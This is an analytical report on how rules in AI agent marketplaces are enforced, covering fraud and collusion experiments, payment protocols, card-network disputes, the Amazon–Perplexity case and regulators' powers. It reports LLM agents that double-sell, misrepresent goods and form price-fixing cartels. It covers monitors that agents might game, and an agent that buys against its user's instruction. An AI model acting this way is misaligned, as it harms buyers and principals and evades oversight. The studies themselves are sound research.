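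When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of how large a price premium each marketing cue can offset, also found that AI shoppers strongly favour whatever comes first. This matters for enforcement because a boycott works only if buyers are willing to look elsewhere. A buyer that accepts the first reasonable offer will keep buying from a dishonest seller that answers quickly.

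### Markets where agents could cheat

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates second-hand markets in which 100 agents trade goods taken from real eBay listings. Agents can rate each other, but the platform doesn't guarantee trades. It doesn't hold the buyer's money or reserve an item once the seller accepts an offer, and it records a sale as complete when both sides confirm it, whether or not the goods exist.

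After 30 simulated days, the researchers switched 20 of the agents to a model they wanted to test and continued the simulation for another week. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, under three sets of instructions.

With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Sales targets and deadlines made every model do this more often. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers agreed to ended as confirmed sales of goods that were unavailable or in worse condition than described. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

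Over one week, agents earned an average of $20 each under ordinary instructions and $33 under instructions to exploit others. Most of the increase came from selling things the sellers never had. Bad ratings might have reduced these sellers' earnings later, but they wouldn't deter a seller that planned to change its name. A platform could easily prevent some of this cheating by reserving each item once a seller accepts an offer, which would stop most double selling without requiring the platform to judge anyone's conduct.

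Other kinds of fraud are harder to prevent through market design. A mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox knows more than the customer, often even after the repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1. Four experts post prices for a major and a minor repair, and four customers each have a problem that is equally likely to be big or small. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, and staying home is worth $1.60. The minor repair costs the expert $2 and the major one $6, and only the major repair solves a big problem. A dishonest expert therefore does the minor repair for everyone and charges for the major one.

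When experts and customers traded only once, the experts did this if they were instructed to maximise their own earnings or had no stated goal. Customers expected it, so none of them bought. When a liability rule obliged experts to solve the problem, every customer bought. This is evidence of a need for enforcement in the strong sense, although the software made the rule impossible to break, which no court can do.

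Over 16 rounds, prices fell and customers came back, but the fraud continued. Letting customers recognise experts who had treated them before, a basic form of reputation, had mixed effects. When the experts were selfish, customers' total income fell from $160 to $55, about half of what they would have had by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated goal, it rose from $103 to $184. Experts told to care about fairness rarely left a problem unsolved. Those told to maximise everyone's total earnings hardly cheated, but few firms would choose that instruction because these experts set prices so low that they lost money.

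A deposit can work where ratings fail. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which only the seller knows whether a product is of high or low quality. The seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product, or $6 by selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one, which costs the buyer $4. In one version, buyers can rely only on ratings. In another, a seller can also stake $8 on its claim of high quality, and a buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the challenged claim is false, the buyer gets the $8.

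If buyers challenge a share *c* of these sales, lying earns the seller an average of 6 − 8*c* dollars, which is less than the $4 it earns by being honest once *c* exceeds a quarter. A seller can refuse to stake anything, but buyers can take that as a warning.

With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were fraudulent. With both ratings and deposits, 14 of 462 were fraudulent (3%), and buyers and sellers both earned more. The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before each round. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end, and about 63% of the answers showed an intention to return under a new name. Theory predicts these weaknesses when sellers know the market will soon end and can easily change names.

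The size of the improvement is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and every agent ran on GPT-4o, a very old model. In further runs, sellers could talk to each other and faced financial pressure. With ratings alone, these runs had only 7 to 10 fraudulent sales each. During a price war, deposits hardly helped, with 8.0 fraudulent sales per run compared with 9.8 without them.

This system also relies on a check that is always right. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, considers a platform that must rely on complaints because it never learns whether a product is waterproof or organic. Yu's proposed penalty ignores complaints below a normal background level, to spare honest sellers who have a few unhappy customers. Above that level, the penalty is heavier for sellers with better reputations, because buyers check their claims less. However, a buyer of old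 hotel prices may never complain, and the seller would then avoid the penalty.

### Promises between agents

Most of these experiments told agents that they were buyers or sellers. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) assigned no such roles, to see what kinds of deals would arise. By the end of August 2026, they had run 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Agents started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little for each call to the model. An agent with no energy left dropped out permanently. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. They could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

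In a separate trial without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. When there was work to compete for, they made gifts and loans, often to an agent about to run out of energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers, 30 of which kept the recipient going for at least another day. In two of those worlds, no agent gave anything.

In some worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles, and candidates promised work to their supporters. The software enforced votes, assignments and energy balances, but not promises. Zhang and Shang counted 54 such promises across the 24 worlds. Winners clearly kept 15 and clearly broke two. The rest did not meet the strict test for either, in some cases because the candidate lost. One leader confessed, "I made you a promise and I broke it," after leaving a supporter without work.

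That is a good record for promises that nobody enforced. But the groups were small, everyone knew everyone, and leaders needed votes to win again. The study's figure of 20 loans cannot show how often borrowers default, because it counts only loans where the borrower sent energy back within a day.

Elected leaders also left fewer puzzles unassigned than a system that handed them out at random. But they assigned themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. In eight cases, an agent voted for a candidate in return for work and the candidate assigned it, which left agents outside the agreement with one fewer puzzle to compete for.

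### Agents that keep prices up

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of outsiders, as when firms agree to charge their customers high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in competition with each other. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, but they learned by trial and error to charge more than competing firms would. They also learned to enforce the high prices themselves. When one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually raised their prices again.

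In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also kept prices above the competitive level. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose, so a firm could cause collusion without meaning to.

More recent models also collude openly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several agents compete at the same location. Futurism reports that in an early 2026 round Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose price-fixing when it faced Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed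 cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

These cartels often broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished that test with the most money. Over the full set of runs, it broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. Breaking a price-fixing deal hurts the other sellers but benefits buyers by lowering prices.

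### A written ban and a system of fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested what it takes to stop collusion. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each run a firm, and both firms can make the same two products. If they produce *Q* units of a product between them, it sells for

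100 − *Q*/2.

The experiment replicates an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms could make the same two products. One product cost a firm 40 a unit and the other cost it 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. If each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. The firms can earn more by splitting the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price.

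| | Competition | Split market |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm, each round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Customers' gain per product, each round | 1,344 | 900 |

The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. When the two firms split the market, they together earn 711 more per round and their customers gain 889 less.

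The arrangement needs no outside enforcer. A firm that keeps to the split earns 1,800 a round. If it cheats by selling 20 units of its rival's product, it earns 2,000 for one round, then 1,444 a round if competition returns for good. By the formula used for honest trade, the firms can keep to the split if δ ≥ (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, which is low for firms that expect to meet again.

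Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, every agent's instructions banned it. In the third, a program checked both firms' output for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product or the two firms changing their output in step. A second program imposed penalties from a published list, starting with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspension from the market for several rounds. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. The irrigators Ostrom studied also used graduated sanctions, though their fines were probably smaller.

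The penalties deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance of detection and penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is 356. A first fine of 35% would cost a colluding firm 630, so it deters only if the chance of detection is at least 56%. A fine of 75% would need only 26%.

The study ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against themselves and each other. It scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market.

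| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average score for Grok but raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings of models. The threat alone was not enough, because the program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

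The result can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because agents in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. These regular reminders may have helped. The monitoring program also looked for the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when they warn that firms could game fixed thresholds.

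A high score doesn't prove that customers were overcharged, either. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm favours a different product, 85 units of each reach the market and the price is 57.5, lower than under competition. The firms have divided the market but are producing too much to profit fully from it. Their profits fell in the condition with penalties, but partly because of fines, so the drop doesn't show that prices fell.

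With only two firms, both collusion and enforcement are easier than in most markets. Each firm could tell who broke an understanding, and the monitor had only two firms to watch, with complete and accurate figures for both. New competitors could not enter and undercut them, and a suspended firm could not return under another name. The firms also had no private channel where they could plan without the monitor seeing.

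More firms would make collusion harder to sustain, but perhaps not by much if the firms are software agents. Suppose *N* sellers split a monopoly profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which competition eliminates everyone's profit. Collusion then holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Agents that can change their prices every minute have a δ very close to 1.

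### Agreements at other people's expense

A population of agents could therefore be very good at keeping its own agreements and still do a lot of harm. Patience, long memories, shared records and binding commitments help a buyer and seller trust each other, but they also help two sellers keep their prices up. If agents keep an agreement without an enforcer, the agreement is worth keeping for them, but it may not leave anyone else better off.

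Agents may find it easier to keep price agreements than to sell honestly, because cheating on a price agreement is easier to detect. A seller that cuts its price usually has to do so in public, where a rival's agent can see the cut and respond within seconds. A buyer may not notice for weeks, if at all, that hotel prices are out of date, so faster trading does little to keep sellers honest unless buyers can also check faster.

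The people who pay aren't parties to the agreement, so they can punish those who made it only by buying less. They may not even know they are paying too much, because they never see the price that competition would have produced. The employees in Project Deal couldn't tell a good bargain from a poor one even when the researchers showed them the results of all four markets.

Competition may limit the problem. Cartel members have always had an incentive to cheat, and Claude Opus 5's broken truces suggest that capable agents respond to that incentive too. High prices attract new sellers, and entering an agent market may cost little more than setting up another agent. A buyer's agent can also ask many sellers for a price in the time a person takes to ask one. These forces are probably strongest in markets such as simple data services, where anyone can set up a rival. They are weaker where a few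 firms control something others can't easily copy, and weaker still if buyers' agents keep accepting the first offer.

Some agreements among agents also help outsiders. If all the agents that query a booking site agree to limit their requests, the site runs better for everyone. Agents have no built-in reason to prefer this kind of agreement to a cartel, so somebody has to identify the harmful agreements and act only against those.

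An enforcer run by the agents themselves is a poor candidate for that job, because a court that answers to sellers could punish a member for cutting its prices as readily as for cheating a buyer. Private platforms have mixed interests too, since a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Affonso (2026) on how platforms and sellers can each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shoppers. Outsiders therefore need an enforcer with a duty to them, as competition authorities have, even if agents never break a deal with each other.

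The harm may not come from any agreement. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) borrows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an "actor", who acts for another person, and the "author", the person represented. A principal who authorises an agent to make a deal is the author of that deal. But when thousands of agents bargain with each other, they settle on going prices, standard terms and ideas of what counts as a serious offer. Nobody authorised these conventions, even though each deal has an author.

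Baronchelli and colleagues ran an experiment in which language models earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent had shown that preference on its own, so inspecting the agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

Ordinary pricing software has already produced prices that nobody wanted. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that each set a price based on the other's, and the price of a textbook on flies rose to $23,698,655.93. Buyers could easily spot and ignore that mistake. If AI agents' prices settled 10% too high across a whole market, few customers would notice, and those who did could not point to a broken promise or a single firm at fault.

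## Who enforces the rules of agent commerce today?

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and the platforms where agents shop, enforce most of the rules for agents that shop for real customers. These private enforcers existed before the agents did. Courts can overrule them, but few disputes reach court. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a cotton shirt for less than $30 when one comes on sale. A week later, the agent buys a polyester shirt for $28, and the customer wants a refund.

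### What the customer signed

Any ruling has to start from what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2 for short, gives agents, shops and payment companies a way to keep a signed record of this. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, sets out the steps for a purchase made while the customer is away:

1. The agent turns the request into limits, such as one medium shirt for at most $30. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the customer, who approves them with a digital signature.
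2. When the agent finds a shirt, the shop sends it a signed copy of the order. The agent signs a "checkout mandate" for the shop and a "payment mandate" for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the order, so nobody can swap in a different one later.
3. The shop compares the order with the customer's limits, and the company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment in the same way. If either check fails, the sale should stop.
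4. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software has to do all the checking. If the customer complains, anyone who holds the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and show what the customer and each company saw.

AP2's signed permissions should settle some disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt but not buy it, and buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. If the shop had required AP2, the agent should have had no signed permission to present, and the sale would have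 failed.

The dispute over the polyester shirt is harder to settle. If the agent left out the word "cotton" when it drew up the limits, and the customer approved them without noticing, every signature is valid and the record proves that the customer approved any medium shirt for up to $30. Somebody still has to decide whether the customer should pay for reading carelessly or the agent's provider should pay for a bad summary, and dispute resolution is outside AP2's scope. Mastercard acknowledges this problem, warning that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent".

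### Who decides, and who pays?

The customer can then complain to the bank that issued the card, as Visa tells its cardholders to do. If the bank accepts the complaint, it reverses the payment in what is called a chargeback, and the shop's bank takes the money from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network makes the final ruling.

The card network's dispute process passes all three tests for a standing enforcement institution. The network keeps the process running between disputes, has little stake in any one sale, and can recover the money whether or not the shop agrees. A shop with too many disputes can also face fines and eventually lose the right to take cards.

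Purchases by AI agents don't fit the card networks' rules well. The networks distinguish purchases that a customer makes in the moment from those that a merchant makes later with stored card details, such as a subscription payment. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that an agent's purchase is neither. If the bank treats it as the customer's, the bank's software looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, and may send a code to a phone, where the agent can't read it. If the bank treats it as the merchant's, it requires an earlier purchase from that merchant, which an agent that shops around often won't have. FBT Gibbons found that by April 2026 Visa had added agent-specific rules requiring verified identities and card tokens issued for the purpose, but Mastercard's public rules still didn't mention agents.

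When a thief commits fraud by paying through a properly authenticated agent, the card-issuing bank generally bears the loss, according to *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* by Worldpay, a payment processor. Worldpay says there is no similarly clear rule for when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

Visa's rules lean towards making the customer pay. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells AI agents, quotes them as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". TinyFish adds that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for agents' mistakes. The customer's bank would therefore have to use an existing category, such as goods that don't match their description, and that complaint should fail if the shop described the goods accurately. US protections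 against unauthorised electronic payments may not help either, in FBT Gibbons' view, because the customer did authorise the agent. American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

| What went wrong | Who decides | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
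| A thief paid through the customer's agent | Card-issuing bank | That bank |
| The shirt never arrived | Card-issuing bank, then the network if the shop contests it | The shop |
| The agent broke the signed limits and the shop didn't check | The same | Unsettled, but the shop has a weak case |
| The agent kept to the limits but bought the wrong shirt | The same | The customer, unless the shop takes it back or the card company covers it |
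| The customer's agent paid through x402 for a shirt that never arrived | Nobody, short of a court | The customer |

The agent's provider doesn't appear in the last column, although its software made the mistake. A chargeback moves money between the customer's bank and the shop's, so the provider pays only if another contract makes it liable. This gives the provider less incentive to prevent errors such as dropping the word "cotton".

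### Lists of approved agents

The card networks also influence which agents can buy. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, an agent shows the shop signatures that prove Visa has approved it, link it to a customer and protect the payment details. In June 2026 Visa announced a registry of agents (Visa, 2026), which Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce* describes as a directory of verified agents and merchants. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a similar scheme, in which shops can admit agents that Mastercard has approved and block the rest. The outside network that delivers the shop's web pages does the filtering, so the shop doesn't have to write any code.

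An agent removed from such a list would lose access to every shop that relied on it, much as an expelled diamond dealer lost access to other exchanges. Disposable names would be less useful, because each new name would need approval. But removal is a serious threat only if many shops use the list. When Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents across Europe in July, more than 30 card issuers were taking part but only four merchants, by TinyFish's count.

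### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

A platform can also bar agents itself if it can recognise them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

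Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's access while the case continued. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

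The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to people and companies that access a computer, and the court held that the customers were the ones accessing Amazon, with the assistant as their tool, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The case has gone back to the district court.

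The ruling against Amazon is narrow. The judges decided only what counts as "access" under the anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could therefore close the accounts of customers who send agents, and nothing in the ruling stops it from blocking agents it detects. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, wonders whether Amazon could also sue those customers. He thinks a provider that does more of the work for its users might itself count as gaining access.

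For now, Amazon decides which agents may shop on its site, within limits set by the courts, and a customer whose agent breaks its rules could lose their account. That penalty is powerful, but Amazon is not an impartial judge. It sells its own goods and has reasons to prefer that customers shop without a rival's assistant, so keeping agents out may protect its business as well as its customers.

### The x402 Foundation

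Coinbase has handed x402, the protocol in the hotel-data example, to the x402 Foundation, a new industry body under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the x402 Foundation, rather than any regulator, as governing the standard that agents use to spend money.

Its members are influential. The Linux Foundation (2026) listed 40 at the launch on 14 July. Seventeen are "premier" members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Shopify, Coinbase and Circle. Another 18 are general members and five are associates.

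Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, each premier member pays $200,000 a year and gets a seat on the governing board. The general members pay $25,000 to $75,000 each and share one seat. At launch, that would have given the premier members 17 votes and the other 18 paying companies one vote between them. Associates pay nothing and have no seat.

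The board has much less power than its membership suggests. It approves the budget, sets the fund's policies, promotes the standard and can create programmes to certify that products follow it, but it has no authority over the technical project, which has a separate charter. The fund's charter also provides no way to hear a buyer's complaint, order a refund or bar a dishonest seller from using x402. The foundation is permanent, but it fails the test of being able to sanction traders.

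Certification could eventually give it some of that power. If wallets blocked payments to sellers without a certificate, the threat of losing one would matter. But a certificate that only shows that a seller's software handles payments correctly would not protect the travel agency from old hotel prices.

### Proving what the parties agreed

Mango Markets had no terms of service when its case reached court, which left the judge with few rules to apply. The Legal Context Protocol addresses that problem. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private arbitration, maintains it with the company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published on 24 June 2026, names Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors.

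Before committing to a deal, an agent fetches the seller's terms, computes their hash and compares it with the hash quoted for the transaction. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to show which terms applied. The terms can also name the law that governs the deal and the body that will hear disputes.

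The terms for the hotel data might require prices less than an hour old and send disputes to arbitration. The seller could not later claim to have promised only "recent" prices. Someone would still have to find out how old the prices were, and an arbitrator would have to rule. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that its protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". The protocol does make existing enforcers easier to use, including the association's own paid arbitration service.

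The cost of a hearing also limits the protocol's use. Legal Context Protocol's draft section *Level 4* treats resolving disputes afterwards as uneconomic for large numbers of cheap purchases. It suggests that a trusted program could compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. The program would detect breaches and do much of the judging, so both sides would need a reason to trust whoever ran it.

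### How much do agents really buy?

The American Arbitration Association cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle more than $15 trillion of purchases between businesses by 2028. Measured trade is far smaller. The x402 payments that appeared to Hodge to come from agents totaled at most $1.9 million and made up between 0.3% and 3.6% of all the money settled.

Some of the rest is probably wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a service look busy. But developers also pay themselves to test a service, and the ledger doesn't record motives, so no filter can cleanly separate the two.

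Coinbase has since reported more than 160 million agent payments on its Base network in June 2026, according to International Business Times. That is about four-fifths of the number Hodge counted on three blockchains over a much longer period. Payments may have surged, or Coinbase may count more kinds of payment. The 160 million payments would total about $42 million at Hodge's average of 26 cents each. If agents accounted for the same share as before, their real purchases that month would be worth roughly $100,000 to $1.5 million. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but 160 million payments could still include very little real trade.

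These figures also exclude card purchases, which only banks, shops and card networks can see, whereas anyone can count entries on a public blockchain. The agents that pay by card, which have the best protection, are therefore the hardest for outsiders to count.

### Demand for enforcers, or inherited payment systems?

An agent that pays by card already trades under a standing private enforcer, because card payments come with a dispute process. Agents may pay by card because their principals won't let them spend real money without an enforcer. They may just as easily do so because shops already take cards, in which case they get the dispute process whether or not anyone wanted it for agents.

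The measures companies have added since then are more informative. Visa wrote rules for agents and built a directory, and American Express promised to cover agents' mistakes. These steps cost money, so the companies presumably expected customers or shops to hesitate without them. But the companies also want to keep agents' spending on their own networks, so they would have reason to offer protection even if agents could trade well enough without it.

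The small payments on x402 also have two possible explanations. People may risk only small amounts when they can't get the money back, or the cause may be card fees. These usually include a fixed charge of several cents or more, which would make cards impractical for a purchase worth a tenth of a cent even if nobody ever cheated. A better test would be a service sold through both systems at a range of prices. If principals chose x402 for 50-cent purchases but paid extra to use a card for $500 purchases, that would show demand for being able to get their money back.

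### Disputes that nobody can rule on

Card networks can settle disputes between agents and shops on different platforms because the banks on both sides have accepted the same rules. When the payment is an irreversible transfer, the two sides may share no such rules. If the travel agency's agent buys stale hotel prices through x402, the seller's host could remove the seller but couldn't order a refund, and the seller could move to another host.

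Circle could freeze the seller's USDC, but FBT Gibbons notes that most stablecoin issuers act only on requests from courts or governments, and that ordinary buyers generally have no right to a reversal. An arbitrator would work if both agents had agreed to one beforehand, and the Legal Context Protocol makes such agreements easier. Mastercard's new service for payments between machines guarantees settlement across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins, but guaranteeing that the seller gets paid doesn't help a buyer who receives a bad file.

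AP2 doesn't yet cover cases where a shopping agent passes its authority to another agent, so there may be no signed record connecting the customer to the final purchase. Disputes over shared resources, such as a booking site that agents have slowed down, often involve no payment, so there is nothing to charge back.

Two firms can solve most of this for a $50,000 order with a written contract, an arbitration clause and a lawyer. The main gap is in small purchases. A seller that cheats a million buyers out of 26 cents each takes $260,000, but no buyer has lost enough to justify paying for a hearing, and none of the companies that handled the payments is responsible for adding up the complaints.

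## Could governments enforce rules on agent economies at scale?

A seller that cheats a million buyers out of 26 cents each is a natural case for a public authority to pursue. The authority would have to trace the seller's agent to a responsible person or company, obtain records of what happened, judge whether the seller broke a rule, and collect a penalty or stop the agent. How much of this it can do depends on its governance capacity, meaning its staff, money, technical access and legal powers.

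### Powers that exist now

Legislators wrote most of the laws that apply to agents' trades with human sellers, online platforms or AI developers in mind.

| | Tracing a seller | Investigating and judging | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All but small marketplaces must collect the identity and payment details of traders who sell to consumers | The European Commission and national authorities can demand records, and national authorities can make test purchases | Up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover |
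| US | Marketplaces must verify sellers that make at least 200 sales and $5,000 a year from new physical goods | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and sue over deceptive practices | Court orders, and fines for some breaches |
| UK | Online sellers must tell consumers who they are | Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a firm broke consumer law | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
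| Singapore | Businesses must register with the state | The competition and consumer commission can investigate, but needs a court to order a firm to stop | Court orders; small claims tribunals award up to S$20,000 |

Most of the tracing rules don't cover the travel agency that bought stale hotel prices through x402, because it is a business, the prices aren't a physical good, and the sale didn't go through a marketplace. Contract and fraud law still apply, but the agency would first have to identify the seller.

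Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model. These powers could stop a dangerous model, but they would be a poor response to one dishonest seller that uses the same model as thousands of honest ones. New EU product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, entitle people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad purchase. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary.

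Regulators are shorter of staff than of legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office had a little over 125 people in 2025. The FTC, which also polices mergers and privacy, asked Congress for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for the 2026 financial year. Its complaints database took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024. The FTC uses these reports to find patterns and choose whom to sue, but doesn't resolve individual complaints. Britain's competition authority began using its new consumer powers in November 2025 by investigating eight firms. These bodies can punish a large company to deter others, but none of them could rule on a million small disputes.

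### Tying agents to people

According to Hadfield and Koh, governments lack a system for registering and identifying AI agents, which is more basic than any of these powers. States can enforce rules on people because they have worked deliberately to establish who those people are. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax them. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies still have to register before they can sue or be sued.

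Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. This would need new liability rules, because the law rarely holds people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is liable only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do, and an instruction like "go make $1 million" does little to define that authority. Making the principal liable regardless of authority would encourage firms to choose careful agents. But if users can't really control what their agents do, some of the liability has to fall on developers, who are better placed to prevent the harm.

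The other option is to make the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court can seize. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that maritime law has long treated a ship as liable in its own right, because its owners may be distant or unknown. But a ship is valuable and must eventually enter a port, so a court can seize it there, whereas an agent's owner can copy the software and empty the wallet.

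If an authority catches one in ten frauds like the one in which the seller took $260,000, the penalty has to exceed $2.6 million to make such fraud unprofitable on average. But if the agent has only $50,000 left to seize, the fraud is profitable even when the authority catches every case. Legal personhood would therefore deter little unless the agent had to keep a large deposit or a principal with money was liable for its penalties.

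Several proposals would give agents lasting identifiers. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and Hadfield (2025) compare the systems agents will need with the protocols that make the web work. These systems would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and remedy harm. Chaffer and colleagues worry that an agent could abandon its identity to escape its record and debts while keeping its skills and money. They want "soulbound" identifiers, which an agent cannot transfer. These would prevent a dishonest agent from buying an honest agent's identity, but someone would still have to stop it from registering a second identity of its own.

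The operators of a register also have to decide how long to keep records. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. The irrigators Ostrom studied, who imposed small fines for first offences, would probably have opposed this. Very long records can also lead buyers to favour a few agents with good histories, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete.

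Registration could support licensing too. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need special training and testing, as people in some professions do. Governments might also confine some agents to approved platforms, where someone can monitor them.

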